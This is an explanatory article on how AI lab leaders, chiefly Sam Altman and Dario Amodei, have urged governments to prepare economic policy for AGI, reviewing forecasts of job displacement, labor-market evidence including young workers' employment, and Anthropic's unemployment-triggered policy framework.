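# AI lab leaders' calls for governments to prepare economic policy for AGI

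## What lab leaders have told governments to expect

Since 2021, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have told governments that AI may take over much of the work people are now paid to do, and that economic policy should be ready before that happens. Altman runs OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor that makes the Claude models. He was OpenAI's vice president of research before he left to start Anthropic.

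They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Amodei prefers "powerful AI" or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and OpenAI has more recently written about "superintelligence", AI that outperforms the smartest humans. The danger for workers is displacement, the loss of a job or of demand for a kind of work because AI does it instead. Displacement differs from exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or that people already use it for. For example, a nurse's job is exposed if AI can chart vital signs and order supplies, but the hospital still needs someone to bathe the patients.

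In 2025, OpenAI described a future of booming investment and a race with China for governments to plan for. Four months later, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned them of mass unemployment instead.

### OpenAI's plan for growth

OpenAI (2025) announced its Economic Blueprint on 13 January, in the last week before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president (GZERO Media, 2025). OpenAI argued that Washington should support AI as it once supported the car. In OpenAI's telling, Britain stunted its car industry with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person with a flag to walk ahead of every car, while American officials built roads and helped Detroit's car industry grow.

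OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) listed chips, data, energy and talent as the four resources that would decide who leads in AI. To get chips and infrastructure built, OpenAI asked for federal backstops (commitments to buy what new projects produce, and credit support) and a compact among allied countries to ease the flow of capital and supplies. It wanted AI models to be free to learn from publicly available information and the government to digitize its paper records. For energy, it proposed "AI Economic Zones" with fast permits for solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors, along with far more federal spending on transmission lines. AI companies would have to give computing power to public universities. A February 2025 revision proposed that tax-favored education savings plans also pay for courses for electricians, construction workers and heating and cooling technicians. OpenAI also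 proposed exempting companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on testing their models from state rules on the same risks.

OpenAI based its case for urgency on an estimate that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects. It warned that the money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States did not attract it. The company promised workers "tens of thousands of skilled-trade jobs" from construction, plus indirect employment. It cited one of its own earlier papers as the source for the new jobs and growth.

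OpenAI's Blueprint does not address job losses. It has no estimate of displacement and no proposal to support the incomes of people whose work AI takes over, and its training measures are meant to staff the AI supply chain. The omission is odd, because Altman had published an essay in 2021 on how to share AI's wealth with every citizen. Perhaps OpenAI left out bad news because it wrote the paper to win over an incoming administration. Maginative's *AI in America*, a commentary from the same month, treated the Blueprint as effective lobbying and argued that even the university proposal would train a workforce on OpenAI's own tools. The claim about OpenAI's tools is a guess, since the Blueprint's text would bind every AI company, but the requests closely match what a company short of electricity and computing power would want. In an infrastructure paper that September, OpenAI (2025) again focused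 on electricity, warning of an "Electron Gap" because China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity.

### Amodei's forecast of unemployment

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in late May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting as the fields at risk, and accused companies and government of "sugar-coating" what was coming. He thought it quite possible that AI would bring a cure for cancer, 10% annual growth and a balanced budget, yet leave one person in five without a job. Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, reported the numbers and wrote that Amodei wanted his warning to get lawmakers and other AI leaders to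 start preparing.

The US labor force, everyone who has a job or is looking for one, is about 171 million people. Unemployment of 10 to 20% would therefore mean roughly 17 to 34 million people out of work, compared with about 7 million at the November 2026 rate of 4.0%. A 10% rate would be about as high as in the worst month after the 2008 financial crisis. It would add about 10 million unemployed people, more than a hundred times the number of construction jobs that OpenAI advertised in January.

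Amodei said this "could" happen between May 2026 and May 2030, so the low unemployment of late 2026 rules out only the earliest version of his forecast. The wide range is useful for a warning but makes the forecast hard to check.

Amodei has also changed what he predicts. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he repeated the claim about half of entry-level white-collar jobs but left out the unemployment rate. He described those jobs sometimes as "displaced" and sometimes as "disrupted", which is a much weaker claim because a job can change drastically without disappearing. He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, reported that Amodei sounded milder in May 2026, suggesting that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spread out into the remaining 10% and get far more done, but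 was gloomier again a month later. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called "significant enduring job loss" "a decent possibility", without giving a probability, and added that such loss might be intrinsic to a technology that replicates human cognition so broadly.

The 2025 forecast included an unemployment rate and a date. The June 2026 version omits both but adds the word "enduring", meaning that the labor market might not recover as it could from, for example, two years of 15% unemployment.

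### The argument from speed and breadth

Amodei uses farming to show how automation ordinarily affects jobs. Machines first made farmers better at parts of their work, and wages rose. Then machines did most of the work, and each farmer's remaining effort produced more. If machines do a share *s* of a job, a worker who spends all her time on the rest can produce 1/(1 − *s*) times as much, or ten times as much at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Employment can hold up through this stage if buyers want all the extra output, a condition Amodei doesn't state. Eventually machines do nearly everything and the jobs disappear. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and 1 or 2% of the labor force can now do the farm work that once took most of it. The other workers moved to factories and later to offices.

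He would bet "pretty strongly" against AI going the same way, and his first reason is the pace of improvement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) introduced the January essay with a passage in which he reasoned that if progress continues at its exponential rate, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. He acknowledged that it might not continue, but so far it has. In January he cited an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans about four hours, with a 50% success rate. METR's figure for the best public models in November 2026 was up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

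Rapid change hurts because people and firms adjust slowly. But Amodei concedes that speed alone implies only an unusually painful transition, after which employment could recover. His claim that job losses might last rests on the range of work AI can do. Entry-level work in finance, consulting and law calls for similar general abilities, so if a technology disrupted only one of these fields, its workers could move to the other two. AI is reaching all three together. It will also be good at many of the new jobs that would normally appear as old ones vanish. The threshing machine, by contrast, could not do the factory jobs that farmers moved into. Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute" because it replaces human work across most occupations at once, leaving displaced workers few places to move to.

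Amodei uses two further observations to argue that retraining will not solve the problem. The first is that AI has advanced from the bottom of the ability range upward. In coding it went from mediocre to very strong, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. If that is right, AI will displace people according to their general ability, which a course cannot change much, and he fears an "underclass" of people who are unemployed or very badly paid. He is extrapolating from programming, where computers can check the answers and training data is plentiful, so the conclusion is less certain for law or management than he suggests. The second observation is that people have usually kept their jobs by doing the parts a machine could not, but AI companies look for those parts after each release and train the next model on them. Those gaps have not closed yet. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's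 head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the Labor Department's list.

Amodei opened the June essay by comparing government to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Two hobbits must rouse him while an army cuts down his forest. Congress can take several years to act on a problem, and Amodei argued that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the full country of geniuses. A legislature that waits until displacement shows up in the statistics will therefore pass its remedy years after people needed it, so it has to prepare before then. This step requires fewer assumptions than the others, because it would hold for a large temporary shock as well as a permanent one, as long as the shock arrives faster than a bill can pass.

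The argument's weak point is diffusion, the time businesses take to put a new technology to use. Amodei accepts that adoption will take years in some places, and says this is why his range runs to five years even though he expects the technology itself sooner. He thinks the delay "merely" buys time, since start-ups will help slow companies adopt AI or else take their customers. But the argument depends on governments having little time. If a typical firm needs ten years to reorganize around AI, Congress has much longer to watch and respond than the Treebeard comparison implies.

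### Whether new work will appear

Many economists and executives think that what happened with farming will happen again. Amodei's critics accused him of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine does is lost to people. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has been the most outspoken optimist. As evidence, he said that companies were employing more software engineers even as AI wrote more of the code (Phillips, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Job Losses Are Complete Nonsense*, 2026). In August he said that AI would change everybody's job but still be a net job creator (webindia123, *AI job disruption inevitable, but tech will be net job creator*, 2026). He expects hundreds of thousands of new jobs, many in the skilled trades (Fore, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of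 thousands'*, 2026).

Amodei accepts that the amount of work is not fixed. But he argues that people got through earlier waves of automation by moving to tasks the machines could not do, and that AI will be able to do most of the new tasks too. The rising number of engineers Huang employs does not show which man is right, because both should expect it at this stage. Amodei says employment can grow while machines do 90% of a job and fall once they do all of it.

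The dispute is then about what work will be left for people. Amodei thinks physical work will not be a refuge for long, because he expects powerful AI to speed up robotics. He is less sure about work that needs a human touch, though he notes that people already take personal troubles to chatbots. By the logic of comparative advantage, people should have something to sell even to an AI that is better at everything, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving him the typing, because her hours are scarce. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive, the small costs of dealing with a human may exceed what the human adds, and wages could be very low in any case. His point about wages is the stronger one, because comparative advantage guarantees only that there are gains from trade, and these can be far too small to live on.

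Anthropic's own economists have put rough numbers on the disagreement. *What will our economic future look like?*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, models the US economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning them probabilities. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, but firms still do most of that work without it. Unemployment in that scenario is 4.6%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). It reaches nearly 12%, just inside Amodei's range, only in the extreme scenario. To produce that figure, the economists had to assume that AI does nearly all of the great majority of knowledge tasks by itself, that firms adopt it quickly, and that it creates essentially no new knowledge work for people. They thought this would probably require AI that improves itself.

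That assumption is Amodei's claim about breadth. The model shows how much depends on it but provides no evidence for it. Some of the outside economists who reviewed a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme case should be treated as a thought experiment. The model's projections could also be too mild, since it leaves out recessions, advanced robots and the further layoffs that follow when laid-off workers stop spending.

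### Whether the warning is advertising

Critics also say that alarming forecasts sell the product. A forecast that AI will soon do a junior analyst's job also suggests to employers what a Claude subscription might be worth. Axios noted the irony at the time that Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting his models' coding skill, a week after Anthropic had released Claude 4.

Amodei said that critics accuse him of "just hyping it up" and that they should ask what follows if his warning is right. He argued that the producers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". By June 2026, people in the industry were complaining that AI needed "better marketing". Amodei rejected that view, denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom", and wrote that people worry about AI because its risks are real.

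An appeal to duty cannot show that a forecast is accurate, and a sincere warning can still help sales. His actions and his company's are better evidence. In the same interview he suggested taxing AI companies' revenue, and Anthropic's head of economics has since published findings that fit badly with the chief executive's timetable. A pure sales campaign would produce neither, although a proposed tax costs nothing until a government enacts it.

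The Chinese news item *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (凤凰网, June 2026) cites a Business Insider report that AI executives, including Altman and Amodei, shifted from talking about job losses to talking about shared gains as their companies prepared to go public. That shift would be strange if frightening forecasts were good advertising, because companies about to sell shares would have reason to keep making them. The report also gives some support to the broader suspicion that commercial timing affects what executives stress. Amodei's milder remarks in May fit that pattern, but his June essay does not.

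By September 2026, Huang was saying "Enough predictions" and calling forecasts of doom "hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He too has an interest, since Nvidia sells the chips these models run on and a government frightened about jobs might slow the building of data centers.

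## What the labs' data and the job market show so far

In February 2025, three months before Amodei's warning about unemployment, Anthropic began publishing the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. The reports don't measure job losses, which economists track through payroll records and household surveys. So far, those records and surveys show little of what Amodei forecast, except perhaps among workers in their early twenties.

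### How the Anthropic Economic Index works

Anthropic samples conversations between Claude and its users. An automated classifier matches each one to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks workers perform in about 800 occupations. If someone asks Claude to find the bug in a program, for example, the classifier matches the conversation to a programming task. Anthropic then counts the conversations to get each task's share of all use, and adds up the shares of an occupation's tasks to get that occupation's share.

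The classifier also sorts conversations by how much of the task the user hands over to Claude. Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if the user gives Claude a whole task ("translate this document") or just sends the result back for changes ("make it more casual"). In augmentation, the user and Claude work through the task together. The boundary is debatable, since someone who sends a draft back five times is arguably collaborating.

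For the first report, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than four million conversations. Software development made up 37.2% of use and writing 10.3%. Augmentation made up 57% of conversations and automation 43%. Automation was becoming more common by September 2025, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* (2025). In conversations from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation made up just over half of use on Claude.ai, its consumer site. Businesses that connected their own software to Claude mostly used it to automate tasks. The newest report, from June 2026, has no headline figure for the split between augmentation and automation.

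The split on the consumer site moved by only a few percentage points in the first year. This probably understates the change, because long tasks that Claude does alone have grown fastest in newer products such as Claude Code, a programming tool. The median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. But people take about one and a half times as many turns on tasks from higher-paid occupations as on tasks from lower-paid ones, so the most valuable work still involves a lot of human effort.

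The Index covers one company's customers, who are not typical workers. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data for about 9,700 users, roughly 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of employed Americans. Only 12% were women. The classifier identifies the task, not the person, so it can't distinguish a marketing manager who asks for a script from a programmer. About 35% of weekday conversations are personal.

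A larger problem is that usage data does not measure employment. A company may automate a report that it never paid anyone to write, or fire a copywriter who has never opened Claude, and Anthropic could not tell from its logs who lost a job in either case. The survey helps a little, though it records only fears about the coming year among people who use Claude often. Ten percent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, which is slightly below the rate at which Americans ordinarily lose them. Over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing a job above 60%.

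### Anthropic's research money

In June 2025, Anthropic launched the Economic Futures Program to fund outside research and collect policy proposals. The company offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in Claude credits, and asked economists to share their findings within six months. It also planned meetings with policymakers at Georgetown University in Washington and at the London School of Economics.

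A year later, on 10 June 2026, Anthropic committed a far larger sum of $350 million, with $200 million for a research fund and $150 million for a fellowship program called Claude Corps (Digital Applied, 2026). Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) describes projects of mostly $5 million to $30 million each, so the fund could support roughly 7 to 40 of them. The minimum for direct funding is $1 million, which is twenty times the largest of the old grants. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits that have run large field experiments can apply, but individuals cannot.

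The first grants paid for studies of AI's effects on the economy, while the fund is meant to test remedies. Its five priorities are how firms introduce AI, help for workers changing jobs, income support, ownership stakes for workers, and public investment. Anthropic suggests a "fire drill" in which a state rapidly expands its best retraining programs to see whether they still work at scale. Other candidates are guaranteed jobs for displaced workers and cash payments that are large enough to live on and last longer than those in past trials.

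Anthropic's agenda contains no terms on its grantees' independence. In it, Anthropic asks for partners willing to publish what they learn at key milestones, which would make an awkward result harder to withhold. But it does not promise them control of their data or the final say over publication, though universities usually insist on the right to publish. The contracts ought to be public because some of the research, such as studies of who would end up paying a tax on AI, will bear directly on Anthropic's profits.

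### Workers in exposed occupations

Two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, tried in March 2026 to connect the company's usage data to unemployment. A team led by OpenAI researchers had already rated which tasks a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast. Massenkoff and McCrory checked which of those tasks people bring to Claude at work. To calculate an occupation's "observed exposure", they counted a task fully if people automate it with Claude and half if people do it together with Claude, then weighted each task by the share of time workers spend on it. If a clerk spends 40% of her time on tasks that people automate with Claude, 20% on tasks they do together with it, and 40% on tasks they never bring to it, her occupation's observed exposure is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%.

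Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, and data entry workers scored 67%. The 30% of American workers who scored zero included cooks and lifeguards. A language model could in theory help with 94% of the work in computing and mathematics, but Claude covered only 33%.

Massenkoff and McCrory then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and the zero group, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They tested whether the gap between the two groups had widened since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Displacement by AI should widen the gap, while a general slowdown that hit both groups equally would leave it unchanged. They found a small increase in the gap that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

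The method could have detected a rise of about one percentage point, so it would have caught what the researchers call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubles from 3% to 6%. The researchers also calculated that if every worker in the most exposed tenth were laid off, the national unemployment rate would rise from 4% to 13%. Job losses would have to be on about that scale for unemployment to reach Amodei's range of 10 to 20%, and nothing close to that has happened.

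The test has two main weaknesses. Unemployment figures leave out people who have given up looking for work, and exposure scores are crude. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, gives an example of the second weakness in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026). He thinks AI could do 95% of what he did as a junior staffer at the Council. But he thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office that hires similar people, are mostly safe because they spend so much time running meetings and building coalitions.

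In a July 2026 essay, McCrory repeated the comparison with newer data and got the same result. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and Lichtenberg reported McCrory's prediction that AI would not raise it noticeably within a year. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, adds that job postings for software engineers had rebounded since May 2025 and grown faster than postings overall. McCrory estimated that AI's output, adjusted for quality, had grown by more than 2,000% in both 2024 and 2025. If displacement simply followed the amount of work AI does, it should have been visible by then.

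McCrory attributes the calm in the job market to the parts of each job that AI still does badly, such as dealing with people face to face. These tasks limit what AI can do alone and make the people who can do them more valuable. He also found that users with more expertise succeed more often with Claude, the opposite of what one would expect if the model could replace them. His conclusion suits a company that sells to employers, but the unemployment figures come from the government, so anyone can check them.

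### Young workers

The best evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from Stanford. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three-fifths grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

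Experienced workers show no such gap, and the researchers found no widespread displacement. Firms are hiring fewer young people rather than firing more of them.

The new figure is not directly comparable with the study's earlier headline figures of 13% and 16%, which came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the simpler measure that the researchers now prefer, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it grew by 4 points in 11 months. The researchers acknowledged that the modeled estimates had become more sensitive to technical choices in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

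Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology companies or to remote work. McCrory stressed that the US labor market has cooled more since 2022 than in any other period on record outside a recession, which hurts first-time job seekers most. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) found that seasonal hiring of teenagers had slowed even in sectors that AI barely affects.

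Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms or account for remote work. Job losses are also greatest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it alongside their own work, a pattern that interest rates would not obviously produce. They took the distinction between these two uses from the Economic Index, however, so this part of the independent evidence depends on Anthropic's classifier. The gap also shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, is smaller in national surveys, and partly continues trends that began before ChatGPT. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

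Other surveys point to a milder effect. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which young people start jobs in exposed occupations had dropped by 14% compared with 2022, which was only just statistically significant. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant increase in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, even when it included people who wanted a job but weren't looking. The studies can all be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job may take a less exposed one or go back to school. The graduate would still lose out, but wouldn't be counted as unemployed.

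Anthropic's hiring fits the Stanford pattern. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior people made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hires. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, the share fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, while the company roughly tripled in size. Few employers use AI as heavily as Anthropic, but people interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also described reduced hiring and few layoffs. AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody has yet established by how much.

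### Counting layoffs

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is about 0.12% of the labor force. The count depends on what employers choose to announce. A firm that overhired may blame AI because it sounds modern, while another may replace people with AI quietly to avoid bad publicity.

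Workers report far more losses. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) noted that three times as many said AI had helped them get promoted. Three percent of the labor force would be about 5 million people, about 25 times Goldman's count. The survey figure is probably too high, because it rests on fewer than 40 respondents, who may not know why they were let go. Still, the estimates are so far apart that a government waiting for displacement to show up in layoff counts would not know which to believe.

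In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, along with positions they left unfilled because of AI. The data on unfilled positions may matter more, because the harm so far seems to come through reduced hiring. Employers would still decide what counts as AI-related.

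### What would count against the forecast

The evidence shows that mass displacement has not happened so far, but does not rule it out in the future. Amodei's five-year window runs to May 2030, while McCrory's prediction covers only the year to July 2027, so they could both turn out to be right. McCrory himself allows that self-improving AI could change the outlook.

A low unemployment rate will not disprove Amodei's forecast any time soon. US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in the recession of 2007 to 2009, so even if the rate were 4% in early 2028, it would still have time to reach his lower figure. An ordinary recession could also raise unemployment, so a rise would not prove him right.

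The gap in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers is a better test. The forecast assumes that people lose their jobs when AI does their work, so it will be in doubt if people hand much more of their work to AI by 2028 and unemployment in the exposed occupations still tracks the rest. If AI use has barely grown by then, the same result would mean only that adoption is slow. McCrory named this gap as one of two signals that would change his mind. The other is a fall in how much human expertise adds when people work with AI agents.

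If the gap for young workers in the Stanford figures kept growing by 4 points every 11 months, it would be about 36% in May 2030, which is severe but short of Amodei's figure of half of entry-level white-collar jobs. A gap that stopped growing while AI kept improving would count against his view. So would displaced workers finding similar pay in other fields, because he expects AI to close off those fields too. If the gap spread to workers in their thirties, that would support his view well before the national unemployment rate reached 10%.

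## Anthropic's plan for responses tied to unemployment

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) lists policies for governments to consider if AI disrupts the job market. Its nine groups of ideas come mostly from outside economists and policy researchers. Some would suit almost any future, such as paying employers about $10,000 a year to train new workers. For moderate job losses, one idea is to spend about $700 million a year on a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. For rapid and severe losses, the ideas include a value-added tax and national funds that own stakes in AI.

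Anthropic wrote that these ideas were not necessarily its own positions. It clearly backed only one, faster permits for data centers and power lines, which its business needs.

In June 2026, Anthropic set out its own positions in an Economic Policy Framework for the United States (Anthropic, 2026). The framework uses triggers, which are measured thresholds at which prepared policies take effect. The main trigger is the unemployment rate, with three tiers: about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. The framework drops the earlier permitting proposals, and Anthropic now supports government rules to slow displacement if unemployment gets high enough.

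### Preparations for any scenario

Anthropic wants governments to start with better statistics. It asks for more money for statistical agencies, new surveys on AI, and a requirement that AI labs and other firms report how they deploy AI and what happens to their workforces. The requirement would cover Anthropic, which now chooses what to publish in its Economic Index. Anthropic also proposes a small government unit to track AI's effects sector by sector and warn when a policy response is needed. The precedent is the Council of Economic Advisers, which the government created to manage the transition after the Second World War.

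The other preparation is to modernize unemployment insurance. Many states run it on old computer systems. During the pandemic, these systems took months to implement emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Modernizing them is probably the safest recommendation in the framework, because it would also help in an ordinary recession, and most aid in a severe shock would have to go through these systems.

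### Tier 1: about 5% unemployment

Unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic published the framework and 4.0% in November, so the Tier 1 measures are meant for the present. The main one is a capital account for every American, which would invest money on people's behalf so that they have assets before they need the income. The federal government already opens such accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults entering the workforce and people in exposed occupations, and later to everyone of working age. Owners could withdraw money to retrain or relocate. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts, which would also give the public a stake in those companies' success.

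Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion near-term job losses. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years but only about $1,225 in three. If Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment by 2030 is right, the accounts will be nearly useless when people first need them.

Wage insurance would work faster. It temporarily makes up part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. For example, if a paralegal who earned $70,000 takes a job at $50,000, a program that covers half the gap would pay her $10,000 a year. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself, because the government spends less on unemployment benefits and collects more income tax. Studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The savings might also shrink in a mass displacement, because when many people compete for each job,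 paying one of them to accept it sooner mostly leaves the others unemployed for longer.

Anthropic also proposes tax credits for companies that adopt AI but keep their workers and move them into substantially different roles. It cites evidence that such incentives preserve jobs during a shock but can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. A government would struggle to tell which workers a company would have kept without the credit.

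The smaller Tier 1 measures include easier entry to licensed occupations, online job matching and training grants. The evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed, but short programs tied to particular employers have raised participants' incomes significantly.

Tier 1 does little for people in their early twenties, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. Wage insurance and job retention measures don't help someone who has never had a job. Young adults would get early access to capital accounts, but cash support for people who can't find a first job comes only in Tier 2.

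### Tier 2: about 10% unemployment

At this level, Anthropic's main recommendation is longer unemployment benefits. A federal program created in 1970 already extends benefits in states with high unemployment, but it often starts late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states. It cites research on the 2007–2009 recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work, which is the usual objection to them. Jobs eventually came back in both cases, however, so the findings may not apply if AI eliminates jobs permanently.

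People who have used up their unemployment benefits would get monthly payments for basic needs, as would new entrants to the workforce who have searched for a job for some time without finding one. The payments would be higher for those who take jobs in understaffed fields such as health care and child care.

Anthropic would also support "regulations and incentives at the firm level that manage the pace of displacement". It argues that the rules must cover every company, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. The economic case comes from a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in which they argue that it can be better to steer or stage a technology's rollout if it causes great disruption and the government can compensate the losers only imperfectly. Korinek is not a disinterested source, since he sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and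 later led the work on the company's economic scenarios.

The framework does not specify what the rules would restrict. A government could tax layoffs, require long notice periods or limit the tasks that companies give to AI, and these measures would have very different effects. Some states have already passed narrow versions of such laws. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the Washington research organization Brookings, calls such laws "brakes". In 2025, Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college faculty and mental health professionals. Bills in other states would make employers assess the effects of automation before they change core job functions.

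Those laws apply at 4% unemployment, while Anthropic would wait for about 10%. By then, millions more people would be out of work, and slowing further displacement would not restore their jobs.

### Tier 3: above historical peaks

Anthropic doesn't specify an unemployment rate for this tier. American unemployment was about 25% in 1933 and 14.8% in April 2020, so 20%, the upper end of Amodei's forecast, would qualify if the threshold were the 2020 rate but not if it were the 1933 rate.

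Existing support would last longer and become broader. Unemployment benefits usually depend on a person's previous wage, but in Tier 3 they would converge toward a common minimum. Anthropic argues that it is hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former clerk when both have been out of work for years. It also wants much more public investment in work that people may still do better than AI, such as care and teaching.

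The government taxes labor more heavily than capital, so if income shifts from wages to profits, tax receipts would shrink as a share of the economy while the cost of support rises. The government would then need new revenue. Anthropic lists possible sources, including higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and a levy on AI use. The money could pay for public investment funds and larger capital accounts, or for universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test.

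But Anthropic's framework is least specific about the outcome Amodei has warned about most strongly, and the company writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario". Fortune's headline, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (2026), therefore overstates the company's position. Anthropic said it was willing to pay its "fair share" and named some taxes that might become necessary, but gave no rates.

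### What the unemployment rate can miss

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is familiar and the government measures it regularly. But the rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. If AI displaced 10 million people and all of them kept looking, unemployment would rise from 4% to almost 10%, enough for Tier 2. If half of them gave up, the official rate would be only about 7%.

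*Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a November 2026 paper from Equitable Growth, another Washington research group, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Equitable Growth also points out that the monthly figures are hard to break down to a single occupation, such as computer programming. Weekly benefit claims are timelier, but they leave out independent contractors and people without a recent job.

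The unemployment trigger could miss harm to knowledge workers. In the middle scenario of Anthropic's own *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI raises GDP by 8% by 2030 and employment in knowledge work falls by 4%. Knowledge workers' wages stagnate, according to 华尔街见闻. Yet unemployment is only 4.6%, so the country would stay in Tier 1.

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed and labor's share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. But national unemployment is just under 12%, below its 1933 and 2020 peaks. Although the economy would have changed more in four years than in the previous forty, the framework's new taxes might not yet have been triggered.

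Anthropic acknowledges that people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse. It tells governments to watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and labor's share of income alongside unemployment, but sets no thresholds for them. An obvious addition would be a rule that the new taxes take effect if labor's share falls by, for example, five points, whatever the unemployment rate is.

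A 10% unemployment rate also doesn't show whether a shock is temporary or lasting, and the two call for different remedies. Anthropic admits that some measures for a short shock could make a lasting one worse by "entrenching the link between income and employment". Retention credits are a clear example because they use public money to keep incomes tied to jobs that may not last. The company expects to phase out some of these tools as conditions approach Tier 3, but firms that receive a tax credit usually fight to keep it. Tier 3 also expands wage insurance, which helps only people who have found another job.

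A trigger works only if Congress has already written it into law. Anthropic asks for automatic action only on unemployment benefits. Congress would have to debate Anthropic's other measures during the crisis, which is the delay Amodei warned about when he compared government to Treebeard.

### Amodei's own proposals

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* came out on the same day as the framework and has fewer hedges. He would "readily accept the costs and market inefficiencies" of measures such as wage insurance and retention credits, because he expects AI's productivity gains to offset them. If AI permanently reduces demand for labor, he thinks long-term income support for a significant fraction of workers will probably be necessary. He suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a UBI, which the framework treats as needing more research.

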